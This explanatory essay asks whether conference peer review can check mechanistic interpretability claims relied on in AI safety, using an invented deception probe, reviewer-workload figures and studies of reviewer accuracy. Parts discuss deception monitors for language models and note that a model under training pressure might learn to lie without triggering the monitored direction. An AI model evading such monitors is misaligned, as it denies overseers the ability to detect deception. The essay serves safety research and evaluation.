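# Can conference peer review vet the interpretability claims that AI safety relies on?

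## What interpretability papers claim and what reviewers are asked to judge

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how a neural network works by examining its internal parts. Researchers look at the numbers the network computes between input and output and try to work out which of them matter for a given behaviour, whereas ordinary testing looks only at the inputs and outputs. Many hope this work will help show whether an AI system is safe, for example by exposing a model that lies. Much of it appears at machine-learning conferences, where a few anonymous reviewers read each paper before the conference decides whether to accept it. Whether reviewers can vouch for a claim by reading the paper depends a good deal on the kind of claim.

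A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer turns long lists of numbers, called activations, into new ones. Components called attention heads carry information from one token to another. A mechanistic claim is a claim that particular parts of the model perform a particular computation or represent a particular thing.

The simplest tool for supporting such a claim is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations. They might record the activations on a thousand true and a thousand false sentences and train a probe to tell them apart. Activation patching goes further by intervening in the network. The researcher replaces an internal value with one from another input and checks whether the output changes. If copying activations from "The Colosseum is in" into a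 run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" changes the answer from Paris to Rome, the copied values influenced the answer.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that, according to the researchers, carries out one task, such as a pair of attention heads that together continue a repeated phrase. Researchers score a circuit for faithfulness, which is how closely the explanation matches what the network computes on a stated test. They might switch off everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains. A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a combination of a few features that people can ideally interpret. The activations for a sentence about a bridge in fog might be rewritten as a "bridge" feature, a "weather" feature and little else.

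### How a claim grows

Take an invented example. A research group prompts a model to answer 2,000 questions, half of them honestly and half deceptively. In layer 15 the group finds a direction (a fixed weighting of the activations that yields a single score) which separates the lies from the honest answers. The group could now write any of these sentences:

1. Deception can be read from layer 15.
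2. The model uses this direction when it deceives.
3. This direction is the model's deception mechanism.
4. Language models represent deception along a direction like this one.
5. A monitor on this direction would catch a deceptive model, so the model is safe to release.

Each sentence needs evidence that the previous one did not need. An overclaim is a conclusion stronger or broader than the reported evidence supports, whether or not the numbers are right. In a paper like this, overclaiming would usually mean asserting a later sentence when the evidence supports only an earlier one.

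A probe is enough to support "can be read" if the group tests it on questions held back from training. The group should also run a null control, which repeats the analysis where there should be nothing to find, such as on an untrained network. Even then, the probe may have learned to detect the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself, because the prompts that ask for lies differ from those that ask for honesty. Existing deception probes have this kind of problem. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that rely on spurious correlations and flag honest answers, and reports that the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in probe performance.

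A failed probe is just as easy to over-interpret. Researchers often score probes by AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the ranking is always backwards. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), truth probes fitted only on compliant contexts scored near zero at a model's final layer, while probes fitted on a mix of compliant and deceptive contexts scored 1.000. The information about truth was still in that layer, but someone who had run only the first kind of probe might have concluded that the model had lost it.

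Saying that a model "uses" a direction is a different kind of claim from saying that something "can be read" from it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability claims with a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. Write h for the activations and y for whether the answer is a lie. A probe result shows that p(y | h) ≠ p(y), meaning that knowing the activations changes the probability of a lie. A claim about use concerns p(y | do(h := h′)), the probability of a lie after someone sets the activations to h′. The probe result can hold even if the model doesn't use the direction, because an earlier layer may feed both the direction and the lie. To support sentence 2, the group therefore has to intervene, for example by adding or removing the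 direction and counting lies. If the number of lies changes as predicted, the group has what Joshi and colleagues call a control handle, but it has not yet shown that the direction stands for deception in the model's own computation, since changing the direction may shift several concepts at once.

Calling a direction "the model's deception mechanism" implies a still stronger claim, that the model needs this direction to deceive and that no other route exists. Patching alone cannot establish either part. Other pathways may be equally able to produce the behaviour, and Joshi and colleagues place necessity on the counterfactual rung because it concerns what would have happened on a given prompt had the component been absent. Unlike a patient in a drug trial, a network can be run again on the same prompt with one value changed, which partly answers that question. The main difficulty is deciding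 what to hold fixed when changing that value.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list what a researcher must assume before a patching result can identify a mechanism. The chosen components must account for all the causal pathways, the patch must not activate a dormant parallel circuit, and the behavioural measure must track the property of interest. The last assumption can easily fail in the deception example. If the number of lies falls after the group removes the direction, the model may have become either honest or vague.

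### How often the wording outruns the method

In a pilot study of this slippage, Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 papers and compared the rung of each method with the rung of the verb used to report its result. A probing result reported with "encodes", for example, counted as two rungs too high. About 53.5% of the claims used wording on a higher rung than their method. The rate was highest in papers on circuits. It was nearly the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space does not explain the mismatch.

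A language model did the main grading behind that figure, with human oversight, and the share falls to 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" are excluded. When the same model graded the claims again through an automated pipeline, it flagged only 41.9%. Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured wording, not whether findings were wrong. Several groups had independently replicated the results of one strongly worded paper in their calibration set. Many researchers also write "encodes" when they mean "can be decoded from". Specialists will probably read it that way, but a policy official might not.

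Lin and Liu looked for stated assumptions instead. Of ten well-known papers they picked by hand, none had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims, though six discussed some of them. Five papers fully treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim, three did so in part, and the two that did not were mainly critiques of the methods. Lin and Liu also report that none of 30 further papers had such a section, but their coders read only titles and abstracts, which would rarely reveal one. The sample of ten is better evidence, but it is too small and selective to give a rate for the field.

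### Other inputs and other models

Sentence 4 makes a claim about language models in general based on evidence from one model. The claim could fail even on that model when the inputs change. Natarajan and colleagues found that a single universal probe improved AUC by only 0.032, compared with 0.108 when they picked the best probe for each type of deception after the fact. A direction that identifies instructed lies may therefore do poorly on flattery or concealment.

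As for other models, Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the field has no agreed principle for saying which of them a finding covers. Part of the trouble is that "the same circuit" can mean several things. Trott proposes five respects in which a finding might carry over:

- functional: components in the other model do the same job, wherever they sit
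- positional: they sit in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth
- developmental: they appear at a similar point in training
- relational: they connect to other components in the same way
- configurational: they occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations

Trott regards only functional correspondence as strictly necessary for two circuits to count as implementing the same function, but the other kinds of correspondence still matter in practice. If the deception direction kept its function in the next model but not its position, sentence 4 would be true in a sense, but a monitor that reads layer 15 could still fail.

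Trott tested the scheme on about the easiest case available, attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. The models were four sizes of Pythia, a family of small open models, with nine training runs of each size that differed only in their random starting point. The heads emerged at about the same time in all the runs, after roughly 1,000 training steps, and a single curve fitted to all the runs explained 95% of the variance. The layer where they emerged was less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the run. Trott measured only where the heads directed their attention, not what the model did with the result, so functional correspondence remains untested even in this case, which is much more clearly defined than deception.

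Trott considers the objection that automated tools will soon let researchers repeat the whole analysis on every new model, so nobody will need to generalise. The reply is that researchers would still want a vocabulary for how models resemble each other and differ. For safety decisions, the objection seems stronger than that reply allows, because a developer deciding about one model mainly needs evidence about that model. In that case, a published paper gives the developer a method to try, but its finding about another model counts for rather little.

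### From a finding to a safety case

Most of the evidence needed to support sentence 5 lies outside the original experiment. The group would need to know how many lies the monitor misses at the alarm threshold its operators would use, how many false alarms they would tolerate, and whether a model under training pressure could learn to lie without its activations moving along the direction. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that an organisation should specify which kinds of deception it fears and match its probes to them.

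Such evidence belongs in a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case might conclude that a company can let a model write its internal software. That conclusion would rest on smaller claims, such as that a monitor will notice if the model conceals sabotage. The deception paper would support that one claim. If the paper's claims are too strong, the argument that relies on it is weaker too, but a reader of that argument may see only a citation.

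Other researchers can check the group's work by reproducing it or replicating it. In a reproduction, they rerun the group's own code on the same data to see whether they get the reported numbers. In a replication, they test the claim again with new code, data or models. A reproduction of the deception paper could succeed and leave sentences 2 to 5 as doubtful as before, because the doubts are not about the numbers. In a red-team replication, the researchers try to find where the claim fails. In a blind audit, one team plants a property in a model and keeps it secret, and investigators must find it.

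### How a conference reviews a paper

At NeurIPS (2026), for example, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, authors submit an anonymous paper with up to nine pages of main text and may add appendices and code. Reviewers then bid for the papers they want to read, and the organisers consider these bids when assigning papers. At ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, reviewers start bidding on the basis of abstracts before the full papers are due, so the wording of a paper's abstract can influence who reviews it.

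Each NeurIPS reviewer writes an assessment and gives marks from 1 to 4 for quality, clarity, significance and originality, an overall score from 1 to 6, and a confidence score from 1 to 5. A confidence score of 3 means that the reviewer is "fairly confident" and did not carefully check the mathematics or other details. Reviewers need not read the supplementary material.

An area chair, who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision, next writes an initial summary of what might change the outcome. The authors respond, and may report new results but may not revise the paper at this stage. The authors, reviewers and area chair then discuss the paper, and the reviewers and area chair continue the discussion without the authors. The area chair then settles the decision with a more senior colleague. NeurIPS tells area chairs to pay more attention to the comments than to the scores and, if they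 overrule unanimous reviewers, to give a justification as thorough as a full review.

### Correctness and significance

Reviewers judge both whether a paper is correct and whether it is significant. The organisers of ICLR, explaining their submission policies for 2027, define correctness as whether convincing evidence accompanies the main claims, and significance as whether the finding is new, unexpected and important. They call significance entirely subjective and correctness mostly objective, though correctness "can require a huge amount of work to verify". Other conferences make similar distinctions. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, has reviewers rate soundness and significance separately, and ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, has asked reviewers which claims lack "clear and convincing evidence" and whether they checked the experimental design.

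Overclaiming makes a paper's findings look more important and makes them harder to check. If the invented group stops at sentence 1, a reviewer can check the claim fairly quickly but may find it dull. Sentence 4 would matter much more if true, but would take much longer to check. A hurried reviewer could easily give the paper credit for the importance of that claim without checking whether it is true.

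NeurIPS rules already forbid overclaiming, at least on paper. Authors must state in a required checklist whether the abstract and introduction match the paper's contributions and scope, and under the accompanying guidance, claims should reflect how far the results will generalise. But authors fill in the checklist themselves. The general guidelines then give reviewers one broad question, whether the claims are well supported, so a reviewer has to notice unaided that a probing result has turned into a statement about what the model uses. Someone who later shows that the deception direction fails may also struggle to publish, because NeurIPS requires negative results to contradict a popularly held understanding. A refutation of a famous claim would meet that requirement more easily than a refutation of an obscure one.

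Another reason ICLR's organisers give for having review is that it communicates credibility to non-experts who cannot assess the research but must make policy or business decisions. These readers see that the conference accepted a paper, but acceptance alone does not show whether the reviewers checked its claims or mainly found them important.

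## How many papers reviewers face and what they can check

How closely reviewers check a paper depends partly on how many other papers they have to read. Submissions to NeurIPS's main track rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to the conference's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*. ICLR's submissions rose 68% in one year, from 11,603 in 2025 to 19,525 in 2026, while its number of reviewers rose only 18%, according to an ICLR fact sheet. ICML 2026 had over 24,000 papers, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026).

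| Conference | Submissions | Reviewers | Submissions per reviewer | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICLR 2025 | 11,603 | 18,325 | 0.63 | ICLR |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 21,674 | 0.90 | ICLR |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 20,518 | 1.05 | NeurIPS |
| ICML 2026 | over 24,000 | over 17,000 | about 1.4 | Dudík |

Each paper needs several reviews, so the workload is a multiple of these ratios. In its retrospective on the 2026 conference, ICLR reports 76,139 reviews, about four per submission, and 18,054 reviewers. The fact sheet lists 21,674 reviewers, which may include people who agreed to review but never did. The lower count gives an average of 4.2 reviews per reviewer.

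ICLR nearly doubled its area chairs over the same year, from 823 to 1,634, so each handled about 12 papers in 2026, down from 14. But the new area chairs may have had less experience. In 2025, NeurIPS had to recruit more of its area chairs from self-nominations and ended up with more first-timers.

The figures in circulation for ICLR 2027 come from social media. Hiemstra (2026) wrote on Mastodon in October that the conference had received 60,000 submissions, and attached a screenshot of a post by Denny Zhou, an AI researcher, who wrote that ICLR 2027 had drawn more submissions than all earlier years combined. The accompanying table ends at 55,972 for 2026, which is evidently a running total, since ICLR received only 19,525 papers that year. The 60,000 is not an official count and may include papers that the organisers will later remove. If it is roughly right, submissions tripled in a year,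 and ICLR would need about 55,000 reviewers to keep the workload per reviewer at its 2026 level.

### Why reviewers become scarcer

Conferences recruit many of their reviewers from the people who submit papers. ICLR's chairs, explaining their policies for 2027, argue that a field of constant size should eventually have enough qualified reviewers for every paper. A field with many more newcomers than experts may have too few, because newcomers' papers need as many reviews as anyone else's, but newcomers may not be able to review in return.

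At ICLR 2026, about 20% of submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. If each paper needs r reviews and a share u of papers has no author reviewing, the other papers' authors must write r/(1 − u) reviews for each paper they submit. With four reviews per paper, that is five reviews at a 20% share and would be 6.7 at 40%. ICLR's chairs expect the share to be much higher for 2027, based on what other conferences have told them.

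The burden is somewhat lighter than this suggests, because the chairs desk-rejected a quarter of the no-reviewer papers, turning them down without a full review. A quarter of 20% of 19,525 is about 980 papers, but ICLR's retrospective counts only 779 desk rejections in all. The two posts may start from different totals, so the 20% is only a rough guide. The no-reviewer papers that went to full review were accepted at about half the rate of papers with an author on the committee, although the chairs say that many were excellent.

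ICLR responded with two caps that start in 2027. Each author may be on at most 20 submissions, and on at most one that has no eligible reviewer among its authors. The first cap can't remove many papers, since fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded 20 submissions in 2026. The second should have more effect, because about 40% of the submissions without an eligible reviewer had authors who had submitted several such papers.

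The chairs concede that the caps may hold back established researchers who come from other fields, or junior researchers with a backlog of good papers that earlier reviewers treated badly. They also concede that the caps give people a reason to offer "gift authorships" to qualified reviewers who did none of the work. Such an author would join the reviewer pool but add no scrutiny to the paper.

AI tools are part of the reason for the caps. ICLR's chairs write that current systems can produce "paper-shaped objects" for people who cannot understand or verify the main claims. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) introduced its own yearly quotas per author in June 2026 and later found some direct evidence of this problem. When TMLR was about to desk-reject ten papers, one of its editors-in-chief offered to talk to their authors, and most could not answer simple or technical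 questions about their submissions. Those ten were among the journal's weakest submissions, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

Conferences also require authors to review in order to get more reviewers. ICLR's 2027 rules require each submission to have a qualified author who registers to review at least three papers, unless none of its authors qualifies. Anyone on three or more submissions must review at least six papers. But three submissions need about twelve reviews, so co-authors and volunteers have to write the rest.

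To qualify, a reviewer needs one accepted paper at any of about 25 conferences and journals, including several in robotics and computer vision, so a qualified reviewer may never have run a patching experiment. Matching papers to the right people would help, but that has become harder too. In 2025, NeurIPS relied less on reviewers' bids, because of evidence that some people were not acting in good faith, and more on automatic matching. Its chairs think the automatic matching probably introduced other kinds of noise. They add that even experienced reviewers may struggle with topics whose expert communities are still emerging. Mechanistic interpretability seems to be such a topic.

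### What reviewers have to open

ICLR reviewers, like those at NeurIPS, do not have to read the appendix, which can be any length. ICLR encourages authors to submit their code and reviewers to look at the supplementary material that contains it, but requires neither. It also recommends, but does not require, a paragraph pointing readers to material that would help them reproduce the results.

How much this matters depends on what is wrong with the paper. In the invented study of a "deception direction", a reviewer could see from the main text alone whether the group tested its probe on held-back questions, reported a null control, and intervened on the direction. That is enough to notice when a claim about what the model "uses" rests only on a probe. Joshi and colleagues found wording stronger than the method supported in about half of the claims they graded, and a reviewer could spot many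 such mismatches without opening the code.

Other faults don't show in the main text. The test set may contain near-copies of the training questions. The researchers may have tried every layer and dozens of prompts, then reported the combination that worked best. A reviewer might find traces of such faults in the code or the appendix, but only by looking for them, and usually has no reason to suspect this paper more than the others they are reviewing.

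Time limits the search further. Reviewers for ICLR 2026 had two weeks to review five papers each, according to a *Nature* article summarised in Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review*. A reviewer who gave each paper a full working day would spend five of the ten working days on unpaid reviewing. A day is probably enough to read a paper carefully and think about its controls, but it is unlikely to be enough to also set up someone else's code, obtain the model and rerun the main experiments.

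ICLR also lets authors revise a paper, including its title and abstract, while they discuss it with reviewers. Revision can improve a paper, for instance if a reviewer objects to "the model's deception mechanism" and the authors weaken the phrase. But reviewers and area chairs don't have to look at every new version, so a policy official may later read wording that nobody reviewed.

Area chairs provide a second check. At NeurIPS in 2025, some of them found serious problems that reviewers had missed, which led the conference to reject papers with high scores. The chairs give no count, so it is unclear how often this happens. Each area chair had about 13 papers and probably could not have examined every one that closely.

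The NeurIPS chairs noticed some reviewers raising their scores just to end an exchange with the authors, while staying silent or critical in private. An area chair who saw only the scores might therefore think the authors had settled a dispute about overclaiming when the reviewer had only got tired of it.

### Machine-written reviews at ICLR 2026

Some reviewers had a language model do part or all of their work. Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that a model had written some of the reviews he received from ICLR 2026 and asked for help on social media. Pangram, a company that sells a detector for AI-written text, then analysed 75,800 of the conference's reviews. Plagiarism Today reports that Pangram classed 21% of them as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half.

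That 21% is about 15,900 reviews. If they had been spread randomly across papers, roughly 60% of papers with four reviews would have received at least one of them.

Pangram also ran the detector on more than 10,000 reviews from 2022, before generative AI was widely available. The detector classed none as fully AI-generated and 12 as AI-edited, which is good evidence that it rarely flags human prose by mistake. This is weaker evidence about what the reviewers of 2026 did. Someone might read a paper carefully, make notes and ask a model to turn them into a review, and the detector might flag that review even though the judgement was human.

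Reviews flagged as fully AI-generated had an average score of about 4.4, compared with 4.1 for fully human ones, and were considerably longer. The difference in scores is small, and the reviewers who used AI may already have been more lenient or more hurried.

ICLR's chairs first responded in November 2025, during the review process. They reminded reviewers that anyone who uses a language model must disclose it and take responsibility for its output. They also warned that reviewers who posted very poor reviews, with false claims or invented references, could have their own submissions desk-rejected. The chairs would use detectors only to decide which reviews to examine more closely.

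According to their retrospective, the chairs then ran two detectors on every review and emailed the area chair whenever both classed a review as entirely machine-written. Area chairs considered that result along with other signs of low quality. Reviewers whom area chairs repeatedly flag for poor reviews will lose their place in the pool. The chairs say they didn't want to punish reviewers who had used a model for the writing but made sound judgements, which seems reasonable. The retrospective doesn't give a count of flagged reviews, so Pangram's figure remains the best available.

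ICLR also asked authors to report bad machine-written reviews to the area chair. Plagiarism Today points out that authors have little reason to report a favourable one. This is a particular problem for overclaims, because authors are the people least likely to complain when a machine-written review accepts a claim that the evidence doesn't support.

Agarwal, Dudík and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report that ICML desk-rejected 497 papers, about 2% of its submissions, because 398 reviewers connected with them had broken its rules on AI use. Stricter rules may not change decisions on papers much. In a randomised experiment at the same conference, Dudík found almost no difference in decisions between a ban on AI use and a policy of limited use.

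ICLR 2026 also lost much of its discussion stage. A malicious user exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the website that hosts the reviews, and released the identities of many authors, reviewers and area chairs. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. The organisers restored the scores from before the authors responded, froze the discussion and gave every paper a new area chair, who had to infer how the discussion would have ended. ICLR says that acceptances matched reviewers' opinions about as closely as in earlier years. That is reassuring about consistency, but the new area chairs may still have missed mistakes that a full discussion would have exposed.

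### Interpretability papers

Neither the ICLR nor the NeurIPS retrospective breaks submissions down by subject, so they don't show what share is about interpretability. ICLR's chairs single out the subject once, citing a post on "theoryslop" and "slopterpretability" by the chairs of COLM, the Conference on Language Modeling. They use it to support the view that current AI systems have poor taste in research questions even when their results are correct.

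In ICLR's terms, that is a complaint about significance. A correct but pointless finding about an attention head wastes a reviewer's time, but it is less likely to mislead a safety decision than a striking claim that is false. However, the time reviewers spend on pointless findings leaves them less time to check striking claims.

COLM is still fairly small, with 2,939 submissions and 856 accepted papers in 2026, according to Klinger's *Conference Report* (2026). Klinger attended as an author and reviewer. He thought the reviews of his own group's papers were very good, and he saw only one paper at the conference that made him wonder how it had passed review. This is one person's impression, and he notes that he knows less about language models than about the subjects of the conferences he usually attends.

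The clearest figures on interpretability submissions come from the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, which runs alongside the large conferences and reviews its own papers. It received 143 submissions at ICML 2024, 320 at NeurIPS 2025 and 801 at ICML 2026, only seven months later. Single-author papers rose from about 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026, and one person was first author of six. Some of this growth must reflect real interest, and some is probably due to AI tools that make papers easier to produce, but the figures don't show how much each contributed.

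The organisers ran the workshop's papers and reviews through Pangram's AI-text detector. In 2026 it classed 17% of reviews as entirely machine-written and flagged at least one passage in half of all reviews. The organisers also found 24 heavily AI-written papers that had received both a clearly human review and a clearly machine-written one. On average, the machine-written review's score was 1.38 points higher.

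This is compatible with a result from ICLR, where AI-generated reviews gave AI-generated papers lower scores than human-written papers. The ICLR comparison is between different papers, while the workshop comparison is between two reviews of the same paper. Machine-written reviews could rate AI-written papers below other papers and still rate them more favorably than human reviewers do. The workshop sample of twenty-four papers is small, but the design rules out the possibility that the machine-written reviews were more favorable only because they went to better papers.

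Human reviewers and area chairs seemed to filter submissions to some extent. The workshop accepted heavily AI-written papers much less often than others, and more than 90% of the spotlight papers had little flagged text. But the detector responds to style, so this doesn't show that the accepted papers made sounder claims.

Style can still affect what a paper claims. The chairs of the NeurIPS 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view, required authors to write most of the text themselves. They warned that AI-generated prose is often slick but "can depart significantly from the authors' original intention". In an interpretability paper, even a small change in wording could make a claim stronger. A model asked to polish "deception can be read from layer 15" might return "layer 15 encodes deception", and an author in a hurry might not notice the difference.

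The workshop's organisers, who specialise in mechanistic interpretability, read hundreds of the 2026 abstracts and often couldn't tell what a paper was claiming or contributing, even after three readings. They desk-rejected 59 submissions whose abstracts were incomprehensible or whose references were badly fabricated. The rest went to reviewers, many of whom complained about the time they had to spend on low-effort, AI-written papers.

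## What experiments show about reviewers' reliability

A reviewer with five papers and two weeks may still catch the mistakes that matter. To test this, researchers need to know what the reviewers should have noticed, or at least what a second group of reviewers thought of the same paper. Both kinds of experiment have been run at conferences and medical journals, and a trial at ICML tested whether rules on AI use change reviewers' judgements. None of these studies was about interpretability, so they are only indirect evidence of how well reviewers vet mechanistic claims.

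### Two committees for the same paper

Cortes and Lawrence ran an experiment as chairs of NeurIPS in 2014, which they revisit in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They chose about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and had two committees review each one independently. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment as chairs in 2021, when the conference was more than five times as large, and reported it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023). The 2021 committees did not know that a paper had a duplicate, but its authors did, because they had to answer two sets of reviews.

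| | NeurIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected if both decided by lottery | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other turned down | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Share of one committee's rejected papers that the other accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

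Two committees that each accepted a share p of papers by lottery would disagree on 2p(1 − p) of them, or 35.1% at the 2021 acceptance rate of 22.7%. The real committees disagreed on 23%, about a third less. About half of the accepted papers would still have changed if the conference had run the process again, because each committee accepted so few. Both accepted only 99 papers, they disagreed on 203, and neither accepted the other 580, including 118 that their authors withdrew.

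The committees agreed even less about which papers were outstanding. One picked 29 papers for a talk or a "spotlight" and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. An official who gives extra weight to a spotlight paper is therefore relying on a judgement that another committee would probably not have made.

Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the inconsistency to individual opinion. They modelled each score as the sum of three parts: the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. After they removed leniency, shared quality and individual opinion contributed almost equally to the variance (1.28 and 1.27). The model implies a correlation of 0.50 between two reviewers' scores for a paper, close to the 0.55 they observed between the two committees' average scores.

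They call the shared part "objective", but it includes any mistake that reviewers have in common. If the phrase "the model's deception mechanism" impresses every reviewer, this method counts the effect on their scores as part of the paper's quality.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also asked the area chairs and senior area chairs of the disputed papers why the committees had differed. In 48% of the answers, the chairs said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. The answers covered 99 of the 203 papers, with responses from both committees for only 18, so the sample may overrepresent the more diligent chairs.

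Some chairs reported that one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof or a flawed method, that the other had missed. The conference accepted a duplicated paper if either committee recommended it, unless the other had found a fatal flaw. It rejected four papers for that reason. In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, and the conference eventually accepted both papers.

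Only four fatal flaws came to light among the 203 disputed papers, which suggests that most disputes were about a paper's value. This doesn't show that fatal flaws are rare, because the experiment could expose a flaw only if one committee found it. A flaw that both missed would look like agreement.

If two committees each have a 10% chance of noticing a particular overclaim, independently of each other, they will agree 82% of the time. Almost all of that agreement is shared error, because both miss the overclaim in 81% of cases and both catch it in only 1%. Cortes and Lawrence similarly note that two committees that accepted papers based on their number of references would be perfectly consistent but still wrong.

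Disagreement puts a lower limit on error. If two committees disagree about a paper that has a right decision, one of them is wrong. The average committee was therefore wrong about at least half of the disputed papers, or 11.5% of all papers in 2021. This limit is lower if some borderline papers have no right decision. Beygelzimer and colleagues put disagreement at 16% when they counted near misses as agreement.

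They found no sign that growth had made the process noisier between 2014 and 2021. But NeurIPS has more than doubled in size since then, and reviewers now have language models, so the result may not apply to current reviewing.

### Errors planted in medical papers

Measuring reviewers' accuracy requires a paper whose faults the experimenters already know. For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, Baxt and colleagues (1998) wrote a report of a fictitious migraine drug trial with 10 major and 13 minor errors, and sent it to the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The 203 who returned a review found about a third of the major errors on average. The error closest to overclaiming was that the paper's results did not support its conclusions, and 68% of these reviewers missed it.

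In two experiments, BMJ reviewers missed most of the flaws planted in papers. For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper that the journal had accepted. The 221 reviewers who responded commented on two of them on average, and hiding the authors' names or making reviewers sign their reports made little difference. For *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?* (2008), Schroter and colleagues gave 607 reviewers three papers in succession, each with nine major errors. On average, the reviewers found 2.6 errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training had only a small effect.

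These figures may understate reviewers' ability. A reviewer who finds three serious errors has enough to recommend rejection and may stop listing them. In the study by Baxt and colleagues, more than half of the reviewers recommended rejection. They found 39% of the major errors, while the 15 who recommended acceptance found only 17%.

A paper also has several reviewers. If each of four reviewers independently has a 30% chance of finding a given error, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. The true figure is probably lower, because some errors are hard for everyone to find. Having several reviewers also helps less than it seems if a paper has one serious fault rather than nine. An interpretability paper might be sound except that its conclusion about what the model "uses" rests on a probe, and a reviewer who misses that fault has no other reason to reject the paper.

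### Errors planted in machine-learning papers

Slides from a 2025 NeurIPS session, *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review*, describe a similar experiment in machine learning. Between 2022 and 2024, Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and collaborators made three variants of a paper, each with one major error in a claimed key contribution. With the programme chairs' agreement, they had the variants reviewed at a leading AI conference and collected 79 reviews. Only one of the 79 identified a planted flaw, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

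That is far worse than the medical results, even though the errors were in the main text rather than the appendix. But the 79 reviews covered three variants of one paper, so they tested only three errors, which may have been unusually hard to spot. Shah's slides list generalisability as an important limitation. The experiment shows that nearly every reviewer can miss a major error in a paper's main contribution, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

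Kim and colleagues also cite Shah's finding that reviewers' stated confidence and expertise did not correlate with the quality of their reviews on objective criteria, such as whether the reviews contained false or unsubstantiated claims. Area chairs may therefore gain little by giving more weight to confident reviewers.

Newer studies have mostly planted errors to test AI systems, which are cheaper to test than people. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite passages in papers accepted at ICML 2025 so that a key claim no longer held, producing 713 flawed papers. They asked five models to rank the passages most likely to contain the error. The best model, GPT-5, had the right passage among its top three in 19.2% of cases and among its top ten in 39.1%, so a reviewer who checked only those ten passages would have missed the error in most cases.

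Later models seem better, though the tests differ. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.5 caught 63.9% of 180 errors planted in machine-learning papers. Its rate ranged from 28.9% to 80.0% depending on the type of error.

A more direct test of overclaiming would check whether an experiment supports its intended claim. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Tampered ML*, using experiment designs from prominent NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR papers. They made a near-copy of each design with a methodological flaw, usually changing only about 2% of the text, and asked models which design was sounder. In about a fifth of the 1,858 pairs, the flaw was a confounded comparison, where something else changes along with the factor under study. The invented deception probe has this flaw if the prompts that ask for lies also differ in wording from the honest ones.

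A model scored a point only if it chose the original design in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Two features of the test lowered that score. Ebadian and colleagues had removed pairs that some models found easy, and people who checked a sample judged only about 86% of the pairs valid. But the task was easier than reviewing in one way, because the models saw the sound design beside the flawed one, while conference reviewers see only the submitted version.

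When the models made mistakes, they tended to prefer flawed designs that looked more specific, more transparent or more conventional. Favoring convention is particularly risky in interpretability, where Lin and Liu found that well-known papers often treat a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim. A human or model reviewer who trusts standard practice will probably accept that inference.

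Missing information may be harder still to catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several AI systems. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and together they caught 93. Litvak had made the seven remaining errors by deleting information rather than inserting a mistake. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a system that objects to everything would do well on this test. *ReviewerGPT?* (2023) reports a similar pattern in an early experiment. GPT-4 found the error in 7 of 13 short papers, and the six papers where it failed all lacked the full proof, so it had no faulty step to find.

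Many overclaims in interpretability also depend on a missing experiment, such as a null control or an intervention. To notice that a group didn't run its probe on an untrained network, a reviewer has to know that it should have.

None of these studies measured how often reviewers catch overstated mechanistic claims. The closest evidence from human reviewers is that 68% missed an unsupported conclusion in the migraine paper, but they were emergency physicians reading about a drug trial. Researchers could probably test this directly by taking a sound interpretability paper, replacing "can be read from" with "the model uses" or deleting the null control, and counting how many reviewers object.

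### Errors in papers that conferences accepted

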